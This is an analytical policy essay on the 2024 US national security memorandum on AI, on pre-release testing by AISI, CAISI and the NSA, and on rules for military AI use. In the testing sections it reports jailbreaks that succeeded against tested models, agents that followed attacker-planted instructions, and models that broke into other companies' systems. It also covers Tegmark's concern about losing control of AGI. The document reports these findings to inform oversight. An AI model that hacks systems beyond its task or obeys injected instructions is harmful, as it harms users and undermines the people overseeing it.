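The model's central assumption is that safety slows progress, which Sullivan denied. His view is often the better one for tools that an agency buys and uses. The assumption fits the development of frontier AI more closely, since a company that holds back a dangerous system loses time. The model is therefore of little use for understanding a border agency's purchase of translation software, and more useful for understanding the leading companies and the governments that urge them on.

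It also assumes a single finish line and a prize large enough to end the contest. Sullivan left open whether AI would develop like that. If progress levels off, the two countries will keep deploying ordinary AI year after year, and coming second in any one year will be a setback, but not one that justifies extreme risks. The assumption that a disaster ruins everyone fits an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, but not a faulty targeting system, which harms the people it hits and perhaps the army that fielded it.

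Enmity is hard to measure, but it was clearly well above zero. In the same speech, Sullivan accused China of using AI to repress its population and to undermine the security of the United States and its allies. The number of teams is less clear. There are two governments, but as Sullivan said, private companies build the technology, and several American ones compete with one another as well as with Chinese firms.

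China would also have a reason to adopt military AI quickly even if Sullivan had never given his speech. Sam Bresnick of CSET pointed out that China's army makes decisions in a centralised and bureaucratic way, and that some Chinese defence experts hope AI will make up for it. The model leaves out this reason because it covers only the part of each side's hurry that depends on the other.

One of its results favours keeping a lead. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.4 with enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.8. A team that is far enough ahead can be careful, which is a reasonable argument for slowing down a rival. But if the measures that protect the lead also raise enmity to 0.8, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.5, and the leader would need a lead of 0.64 to be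 as careful as before. Whether a policy of staying ahead makes the world safer depends on whether it raises the lead or the enmity by a larger proportion.

### What safety groups thought of the memorandum

The Future of Life Institute published its statement four days after the launch. Hamza Chaudhry, its US policy specialist, praised the larger role for AISI and the plans to bring more AI expertise into government. He called the memorandum a "critical step" towards dealing with the risks of unchecked AI development, especially in defence and weapons.

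Chaudhry warned against a purely competitive approach, arguing that Biden's own goal of an international framework for AI would be harder to reach without cooperation. He wanted the government to work actively with strategic competitors as well as allies, which corresponds to less enmity in the race model.

A reporter on the press call had already raised Chaudhry's other demand, for compulsory requirements, by asking whether the administration would make companies' promises binding rather than leave them to the "whims of these CEOs". An official replied that work with Congress was continuing, and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's commitments on its own use of AI. The official described the Framework fairly, but also in effect conceded that the White House had no new means of holding back a company that chose to race, which is where a binding rule would matter most. If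 every team must meet the same minimum, none gains by going below it, but an American law would bind only American teams.

Other groups concerned with AI risk were less critical. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds NatSec Memorandum on AI* (2024) welcomed the document as one that "addresses safety, advances leadership, builds international cooperation". The group's president, Brad Carson, a former acting under secretary of defence, liked its flexibility, which he thought would leave the United States well placed however AI developed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #43* summarised the tests, deadlines and prohibitions without taking a side.

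The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Experts Weigh in on President Biden's Artificial Intelligence National Security Memorandum* (2024) commended the memorandum and urged the next administration to keep its main elements. The institute's list of AI risks includes "fueling a race to the bottom", and the institute thought its list matched easily with the nine risks the memorandum required agencies to manage. But each agency must manage those nine risks in its own use of AI, and no agency can manage a race between countries by improving its own procedures.

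These responses make it less likely that Biden had abandoned safety, since people who work on AI risk would have been among the first to object. They had reasons to be polite, because the election was less than two weeks away and they wanted the winner to keep the memorandum's good provisions. Still, most of them seem to have accepted American leadership as a goal and judged the memorandum by its safeguards.

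### Amodei's case for a lead and Tegmark's case against racing

Earlier that month, before Biden signed the memorandum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had started a sharper argument about leadership with his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described how powerful AI might benefit the world and, in a section on peace, argued that democracies should have it first.

Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would by itself favour democracy. If anything, it would improve propaganda and surveillance, two of an autocrat's main tools. So he wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. His "current guess" at the best way to do this was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its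 adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms. Amodei admitted that this would be very difficult and would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to combine pressure with generosity.

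Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, responded within days in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that if the West pursued the entente strategy, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would then cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

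He based this on a prediction that companies would probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knew how to control it. AGI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He wrote that most work on making chatbots behave trains them not to say bad things, but leaves open whether they want bad things. He pointed out that Amodei also took the danger of losing control seriously, and differed mainly in expecting to avoid it.

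Tegmark therefore accepted the race model's account of how rivals drive each other to cut corners, but he was more pessimistic about what winning would bring. In the model, a team can always choose to be safe by going more slowly. Tegmark doubted that anyone could yet build a safe AGI at any speed. If both governments believed him, neither would have a reason to hurry, because winning would be worth nothing. A suicide race requires at least one side to think he is wrong, and he called the false hope that keeps it going "hopium".

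His alternative was "tool AI", which he defined as AI that people can control and that helps them with particular goals. Governments would permit any tool that met binding national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give numerical guarantees of safety, comparable to the limit on the risk of a nuclear meltdown, which he put at less than 0.0001% a year. The United States and China would each adopt such standards in their own interest, without having to trust each other. They could later harmonise their rules and press the rest of the world to follow.

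The proposal doesn't require a treaty with rivals first, but it depends on a test that can tell controllable AI from uncontrollable AI, and Tegmark thought existing tests were likely to be inadequate. It also depends on how people weigh two dangers, since someone who thinks a lasting AI-powered dictatorship is much more likely than a loss of control may accept a race that Tegmark would refuse. Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", which in the model's terms puts enmity close to 1, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

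On this question the memorandum is closer to Amodei. Biden wanted to lead in frontier models, protect the chip supply chain and keep advanced chips from adversaries, all parts of the entente strategy. Tegmark's objection applies to only part of the memorandum, the goal of leading the world's development of ever more capable general systems. He counted existing military AI as tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons, and he was happy for governments to go "full steam ahead" with tools that met the standards. Agencies could therefore follow most of Sullivan's advice on adoption without going against Tegmark's position, provided that the standards were binding.

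Both men qualified their positions. In November 2024 Tegmark was still, in effect, comparing the race to a suicide pact, and wanted governments to regulate AI as they do human cloning and bioweapons, according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024). Yet Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* reported that he expected the US and China to impose safety standards. By September 2026 his institute had welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but complained that the situation needed practical solutions. Amodei returned to the dangers in a 38-page sequel, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described. He worried that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong, and doubted whether existing institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them.

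### The official answer on China

Sullivan answered the charge that Washington was only competing by pointing to its diplomacy with China. Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed in San Francisco, almost a year before the speech, to hold talks on AI risk and safety. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for what he called a "candid and constructive initial conversation". He said the United States should always be willing to talk with China about AI, to understand the risks better and to correct misperceptions. He also mentioned the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States had sponsored and China had co-sponsored.

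Talks of this kind could reduce hostility, which lowers the risk of disaster in every case in the race model. If they only reveal how capable each side is, the benefit depends on how hostile the two sides already are. In the two-team example, moving from private to shared knowledge of capabilities cuts the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% at half enmity, but leaves it at 67% at full enmity. Owen Daniels of CSET saw the memorandum as another signal to competitors that the United States meant to use military AI responsibly, though he thought it was not yet clear whether they would believe such signals.

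Sullivan could point to only one meeting of experts in the year since San Francisco, and he immediately added that the talks did not lessen American concerns about China's use of AI. In the same speech he previewed new rules on exports of advanced chips. The talks show that the administration had not taken the purely competitive approach that Chaudhry warned against, but they had not yet given either country a reason to slow down.

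## The testing of frontier models before release

The safety-institution reading depends mainly on subsection 3.3 of the memorandum, where Biden specified who would test commercial frontier models before release and for which dangers. Sullivan's case for safeguards hardly covers these tests, so they are the hardest part of the memorandum to explain as a way of winning a race.

### How the tests were meant to work

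In its unclassified tests, AISI had to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons, and how far the model could act on its own. AISI also had to consider, where appropriate, risks to privacy, free expression and other rights.

Agencies that already held the relevant secrets would run the classified tests. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would test whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons were further off, and Biden asked only for a plan and a pilot project. He told the planners to make sure nobody would mistake the tests for work on new weapons.

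This division has a practical reason. If a tester asks a model how to shape a component of a nuclear bomb, only someone who knows the real design can tell whether a confident reply is dangerous or nonsense, and American law keeps such designs secret even from most of the company's staff. The government could therefore offer a test that companies could not run themselves, which gave them a reason to join a voluntary scheme.

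A model that went through the whole process would pass through these steps:

1. The developer agrees to the tests and gives the agencies access to the model.
2. AISI runs the unclassified tests, and the NSA and the Energy Department run the classified ones. The Energy Department has 30 days to complete its first evaluation. It tests the model as it comes and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out hidden abilities.
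3. The other agencies send AISI their results within 30 days of finishing, as far as secrecy rules allow.
4. AISI gives its findings and any suggested fixes to the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies before release.
5. The developer decides what to change and when to release the model.

Subsection 3.3 gave no official the power to stop a release, however bad the test results were. The results could still put some pressure on a company, because one that ignored a warning known to the White House would find it hard to claim ignorance after an attack.

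Biden also told AISI to recommend benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for science, mathematics, computer code and general reasoning. These benchmarks measure how capable a model is, whether or not it is dangerous. The ability to measure this is as useful for following a race with China as for managing risk, and CAISI later used it for both.

### A civilian office among security agencies

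The memorandum put safety testing only partly inside the national security system. AISI reported to the president through the national security adviser and collected results from agencies that handle classified information. But it was a civilian office, and under subsection 3.3(d) the agencies with the most money and influence did not need its approval for the systems they used.

Companies may be more willing to give an unreleased model to a civilian standards office than to an intelligence agency, and a standards office can publish its methods and work openly with universities and foreign governments. But a civilian office is at a political disadvantage, because generals will defend the budget of a testing office they rely on, while members of the public who are safer because of AISI's work will probably never hear of it.

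Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET had doubts beyond AISI's shortage of money and staff. He pointed out that testing models, developing benchmarks and judging safeguards are highly technical jobs that require top talent, and he found it unclear how AISI would divide the work with "expert agencies" such as the NSA. For example, Biden told both agencies to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, AISI using unclassified methods and the NSA using classified ones. He told them to coordinate but did not settle whose judgement would count if they disagreed.

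Another weakness was that participation was voluntary. A company that was in a hurry or suspected a bad result could decline testing, so AISI might miss the models it most needed to examine.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI had already tested one frontier model when Biden signed the memorandum. Under its August 2024 agreement with Anthropic, it examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, two days before the signing, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. They published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December, so AISI had tested two frontier models four months before Biden's deadline.

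The testers examined both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. For the cyber tests, AISI used 40 public challenges in which a model has to find and exploit a deliberate flaw to retrieve hidden text. Sonnet solved 13, one fewer than the best model in the comparison, an early version of o1. The full o1 solved 18, including three cryptography puzzles that none of the other models had solved. This was a clear improvement, but a model that can solve practice puzzles cannot necessarily break into well-defended computer systems, such as a bank's.

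The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, with worse results. AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked on the version it tested. It noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. The findings became public four weeks after Anthropic began selling the model.

Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and staff. These tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since the tester may not have found the right way to ask. Neither company announced a delay in response to the results. The 2024 tests showed that the procedure worked when developers cooperated and testers found nothing very alarming, but no one had to choose between speed and safety because of them.

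In November AISI also dealt with part of Shea-Blymyer's worry about other agencies by setting up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce brought together experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. NIST said its purpose was to address national security concerns and strengthen American leadership in AI, which combines both readings of the memorandum. The taskforce outlasted the Biden administration, and NIST reported in May 2026 that it had continued to expand.

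### A new name and a changed mission

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the office had no power to limit anyone. He said CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while making sure that commercial systems stayed secure.

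The office's duties changed less than this language suggests. Lutnick kept it as industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, the role Biden had given AISI. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and its list no longer included privacy and discrimination. He also told it to assess rival countries' AI systems, including the danger of hidden backdoors and foreign influence. A month later, Trump's main AI strategy paper, the AI Action Plan, gave CAISI a role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

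In its best-known evaluation of 2025, CAISI reported in September that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American models and were much less secure. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Senator Budd's office (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models, and presented this work as part of the fight to maintain American leadership.

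These are genuine safety findings, since an agent that obeys an attacker can harm its user whatever country it comes from. They also help American companies sell their products, which may be one reason an administration committed to competition kept a testing office that its predecessor had founded for safety.

CAISI found faults in American products too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had discovered two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. Sullivan's argument works better here than for weapons tests, because customers will not trust an agent that strangers can control and the repair was quick.

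On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of companies with testing agreements from two to five. The new agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research. CAISI had already renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

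Developers may also give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. When a model refuses a request, testers learn only that a safeguard worked on that occasion. They also need to know what the model can do without safeguards, because a spy who steals it can remove them.

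CAISI's leadership was unsettled. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April and lost the job after four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Chris Fall succeeded him. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the new agreements, made that same week, as a sign that the White House was becoming more cautious about AI.

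### The order of 2 June 2026

Four weeks later, Trump gave the NSA the central role in a new review of frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is mainly about cyberattacks. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

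A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose some of those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies and hospitals can get the model early and repair their systems before criminals can use the model. The delay therefore has a defensive purpose even if the testers find nothing the developer needs to change.

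| | Memorandum of October 2024 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central agency | AISI | NSA |
| Dangers covered | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and autonomy | Hacking ability |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| When | Before public release | Up to 30 days, before release to other trusted partners |
| Methods | Unclassified and classified tests | Classified benchmarks |
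| Findings go to | Developer, national security adviser and other agencies | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |

The order is much narrower than subsection 3.3. Its review would not apply to a model that could teach a novice to make a virus more infectious but was poor at hacking, because that model would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. But the order does not name CAISI, and the Commerce Department's only part in designing the new process was to be consulted through the director of NIST. On cyberattacks, Trump decided the question that Biden had left open about AISI and the NSA in favour of the NSA.

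The drafting also gives rare evidence of how conflicts between speed and safety are settled. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry. The version he signed kept the review but cut the period by two thirds, as companies had wanted, and ruled out using it to create any compulsory licence.

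Observers disagreed about how large a change this was. PPC Land called the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of the safety review Trump had abolished in January 2025, since both gave the government a look at powerful models before their public release. The comparison is fair as to purpose, but Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their own tests, whereas Trump's invited them to hand over the model. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* described the June directives, including the assurance testing in NSPM-11, as the latest shift by an administration struggling to find a clear policy.

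The later export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, supported that description. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called this ban chaotic and argued that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before allowing them back on the market. They also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave them early access to a specialised cybersecurity model. The voluntary reviews were thus in use within weeks.

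### Tests without public results

The public learned less about testing as the government's interest in it grew. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in the week after the June order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. At the end of the month, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials to ask that CAISI resume publishing. His letter based the request on CAISI's value to American leadership, which suggests that by then the best way to defend a safety office in Washington was to argue that it helped the country compete.

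The new testing scheme was secret too. On 3 August a White House official said that the details of the voluntary hacking tests were final, but did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Only days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 4 August Forlini reported that the White House would share the framework only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

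Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests would let a developer train its model to do well on them, or show an attacker what the NSA looks for. NIST took account of the first problem in an evaluation platform it launched in July, which grades models on data that nobody else has, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But a government can keep its test questions secret and still publish which models qualify, how long the review lasts, and what happens after a bad result. Without these rules, an outsider cannot tell whether the review is demanding or just a formality.

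In a letter to Trump dated 9 September, which ARI (2026) published, advocates welcomed his efforts to advance AI safely but wanted the White House's testing framework made public and developed openly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished that month. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

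Biden's scheme was also partly closed. AISI was to report its findings to the president each year, and the NSA's tests were classified from the start. But Biden also told AISI to publish guidance for developers, and the institute chose to publish its results on Sonnet and o1, so anyone could read that most of the jailbreaks had worked. In the summer of 2026, only the company and the government might have known about a similar finding.

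### The accord and the outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new official name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to set up four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

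1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised that their models would not hack into other systems in unintended ways, which several had recently done. The accord covers biological and chemical dangers, which Trump had left out of the June order, and harm that a model causes without a human attacker. In both respects it is closer to Biden's subsection 3.3. But each company runs all four layers itself or hires the people who do, and government testers have no part in them.

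Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The signatories set no dates in September. At a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December, they agreed to hire the outside auditors and form the internal teams by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline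 for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

An auditor with regular access to a company may see more than a government office that gets a model for 30 days. It can examine how the company trained the model and whether staff ignored earlier warnings. But the company pays the auditor and can replace it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient that CAISI does not have. An auditor is also unlikely to have the nuclear secrets or intelligence reports needed for the most sensitive tests, so audits can add to government testing but cannot replace all of it.

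### The task, the institution and the idea

Pre-release testing has lasted better than the memorandum's other tasks. In October 2024, American officials were examining frontier models before release, and they were still doing so in the summer of 2026, with more companies taking part. The testing continued despite a change of president, the revocation of the 2023 order and a commerce secretary who thought the office had held innovators back. This is strong evidence against the expectation that safety testing would end when Biden left office.

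CAISI survived in a weaker position. It kept its staff role as industry's contact and gained new partners, but it lost the lead on deciding which models have dangerous hacking capabilities and, at least for a time, the right to publish. Shea-Blymyer's concern about its unclear relations with the security agencies proved well founded, as Trump settled those relations without giving CAISI much say.

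It is less certain how much of this the memorandum caused. AISI had signed its first agreements and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the memorandum was issued, and by May 2026 CAISI described its work as following Lutnick's directives and Trump's Action Plan, not Biden's charter. The charter may still have helped in early 2025. After Trump revoked the 2023 order, it was the main presidential instruction that gave AISI a purpose, and companies and other agencies could keep treating the office as the government's tester while the new administration decided what to do. By the time Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, three days after his own order on testing, the reviews no longer depended on it.

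The idea that the government should see a dangerous model before the public does now has support in both parties, but officials returned to it in 2026 largely because models had become much better at hacking. They would probably have wanted some kind of review even if Biden had never signed the memorandum. His memorandum gave a civilian tester responsibility for many kinds of danger, and Trump's June order has no such tester. The safety-institution reading was therefore right that testing would last but wrong about who would run it. Trump's order places safety testing more firmly inside the national security system than Biden's memorandum did, because the NSA now decides which models qualify.

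## The rules for AI use by military and intelligence agencies

The Framework governed the agencies' own use of new and existing AI in national security systems, a legal term for the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified work. The White House budget office had already written rules for the rest of the government's AI, and every government use of AI had to follow one set of rules or the other.

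### Bans, high-impact uses and rules for staff

The White House prohibited nine uses. Most of the bans have an exception or a qualifying word.

| Agencies could not use AI to | Limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising rights such as free speech | Applies only if that is the sole basis |
| Suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applies only to unlawful acts |
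| Disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion, disability or similar traits | Applies only to unlawful acts |
| Detect or infer a person's emotions | Allowed for a "lawful and justified reason" |
| Infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data | Applies only if the AI relies solely on such data |
| Estimate casualties and damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and trained human oversight |
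| Make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry | AI may contribute to the decision |
| Issue intelligence reports that rest solely on AI | Allowed with a sufficient warning to readers |
| Remove the human in the loop from decisions on using nuclear weapons | No exception |

An agency broke one of these bans only if it used AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing. If a screening tool unintentionally stopped more Muslims than other travellers, the agency would not have broken the ban on religious discrimination. But if the tool counted as high-impact, the agency would still have had to find and reduce the bias.

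A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, people's rights or safety. Agencies had to presume this when AI controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, an insider threat or another threat to national security
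- deciding someone's immigration status or entry to the United States
- uses on the budget office's list of risks to rights and safety, such as face recognition, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration
- handling chemical, biological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon
- running malicious software that rewrites its own code or spreads without human oversight
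- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

Immigration decisions appear on both lists. AI could do all the work leading up to a decision, as long as an official made the final one. An official who approved 200 recommendations a day without reading them might have satisfied the wording of the ban, so preventing this depended largely on a separate requirement to keep staff from relying too heavily on AI.

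Another set of rules protected federal staff, including soldiers and people with a job offer, when AI significantly influenced decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal or medical diagnosis. Unlike people outside the government, they had a right to be told by the agency when AI had informed a decision against them and, where practicable, to dispute it before a human.

AI in autonomous weapons remained under the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09.

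### A casualty tool from proposal to approval

Suppose an air force planning staff wants software that studies drone footage and building records to predict how many civilians a bomb would kill. The prohibited list bars this use unless the staff tests the software rigorously throughout its life and trained people remain responsible for the estimates. If commanders will treat the estimate as a principal basis for ordering a strike, the use also counts as high-impact, and the minimum practices apply.

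The staff begins with a written assessment of risks and benefits. It has to explain why the software would do the job better than alternatives such as analysts working by hand, and how the software could fail, for example because a camera cannot see a family in a cellar. The staff also has to examine the data behind the software. Software trained on footage of farming villages may work poorly in a crowded city. A company that will not hand over its training data must at least describe them. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the staff should drop the project.

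The staff then tests the software in realistic conditions. Suppose they try it on 100 past strikes in which analysts expected no civilian deaths, but investigators later found that civilians had died in 12. The software predicts deaths in four of those 12, which improves on the analysts but still misses eight. The Framework set no maximum error rate, so the Pentagon would have to decide whether missing eight was acceptable.

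Someone who did not help develop the software then evaluates it, "to the extent practicable", and gives the results to the department's AI governance board, a committee of senior officials. The staff checks for harmful bias, trains the operators to recognise the software's errors and decides who will be accountable for its use. Senior leaders approve uses that carry significant risks. After that, the staff must monitor the software, review it periodically and give operators a way to report problems. The department must also list the software in the inventory of high-impact uses that it prepares each year for the national security adviser.

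No one outside the executive branch takes part in any of these steps, and the chief AI officer has a role in several. This officer chairs the governance board or chooses its chair, oversees compliance, and may carry out the independent evaluation. That is a lot of power for someone who must also remove barriers to the responsible use of AI and promote its benefits within the agency.

### How a waiver worked

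The chief AI officer could also exempt a particular tool from one or more of the minimum practices. A waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it. The officer first had to consult the agency's privacy and civil-liberties officers "or other relevant agency officials", and then explain in writing why following the practice would have one of these effects:

- It would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety.
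- It would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.
- It would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

Safeguards sometimes conflict, so one can increase risks to privacy. For example, to check whether a tool works equally well for different ethnic groups, an agency may need to collect data on people's ethnicity. The other two grounds let an agency put its mission ahead of the safeguards.

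The White House told agencies in the memorandum itself to balance safeguards against the need to use AI to "preserve and advance" critical missions. The Framework's test was stricter. A safeguard had to be an unacceptable impediment, and it was not enough that a tool would advance a mission. However, the officer responsible for AI adoption decided what was unacceptable.

The officer could waive the minimum practices but not the bans. For the casualty software, the officer could waive the independent evaluation but not the rigorous testing or the trained oversight, because using the software without them was prohibited. No ban covered the use of untested tools to pick out suspected terrorists, so the officer could waive testing for those tools entirely.

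Suppose an intelligence agency hears of a bomb plot and has a new tool that compares 100,000 recent travellers with the records of known suspects. The vendor says the tool wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. A realistic test would take three months and show that the true rate is one in 100, because the tool confuses different spellings of Arabic names. A waiver would let the agency use the tool the same day, but it would get about 1,000 false matches instead of the roughly 100 it expected.

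The waiver may save lives if the plot is real, and few officials would wait three months in that position. But it harms the roughly 900 additional people whom the tool wrongly flags. The Framework allowed the officer to put an urgent mission ahead of safeguards when the two conflicted, but required the officer to justify that choice for each tool and reconsider it every year.

Several people had to learn of a waiver, but the amount of detail fell with their distance from the agency.

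| Who learned of a waiver | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agency leadership | Scope, reasons and evidence | Immediately |
| Department head and national security adviser | Scope, reasons and evidence | Within three days |
| Readers of the civil-liberties officers' reports | Scope, reasons and evidence, apart from secret sources and methods | Every year |
| The public | Total number of waivers and number still active | Every year |
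| People whom the tool affected | Nothing about their own case | Never |

Under a 2007 law passed after the 9/11 Commission, the civil-liberties officers' reports go to congressional committees. This gave legislators an indirect way to learn about waivers, even though the memorandum did not require agencies to report to Congress.

The officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers. If the conditions in which an agency used the tool changed significantly, the officer had to reassess the waiver before the year was over.

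### Narrow bans and internal oversight

In his response for Just Security, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the new requirement that agencies track AI systems and assess them for bias, but complained that agencies would go on policing themselves. The chief AI officer's many roles support this complaint, as does the fact that the "independent" evaluator could be another official of the same agency.

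Toomey also objected to the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for their speech. He said intelligence officials at Homeland Security and the FBI had easily got round similar rules by naming some additional reason, however vague. For instance, an agency could follow an activist because of her speeches and one phone call to a foreign number, and truthfully say that the speeches were not its only reason. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center made the same point and called most of the bans very narrow.

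The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, asked ten specialists to annotate the memorandum and summarised their views in *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists praised the unclassified reports and the role of privacy officers, but found some bans narrowly drafted and the definition of national security systems too broad, and said staff training might be inadequate. Toomey and Patel were among the ten, so the review is only partly independent support for their criticism.

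Patel focused more on how the rules would work in practice. She noted that outsiders would not know which programmes came under the Framework and which under the budget office's rules, so they could not judge the safeguards. Annual reports by civil-liberties officers had often lacked detail, perhaps because agency leaders had vetted them. At Homeland Security, she said, offices with weak powers and little support from their leaders had consistently failed to stop religious profiling and the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs. She wanted some of the new AI specialists to work only on oversight.

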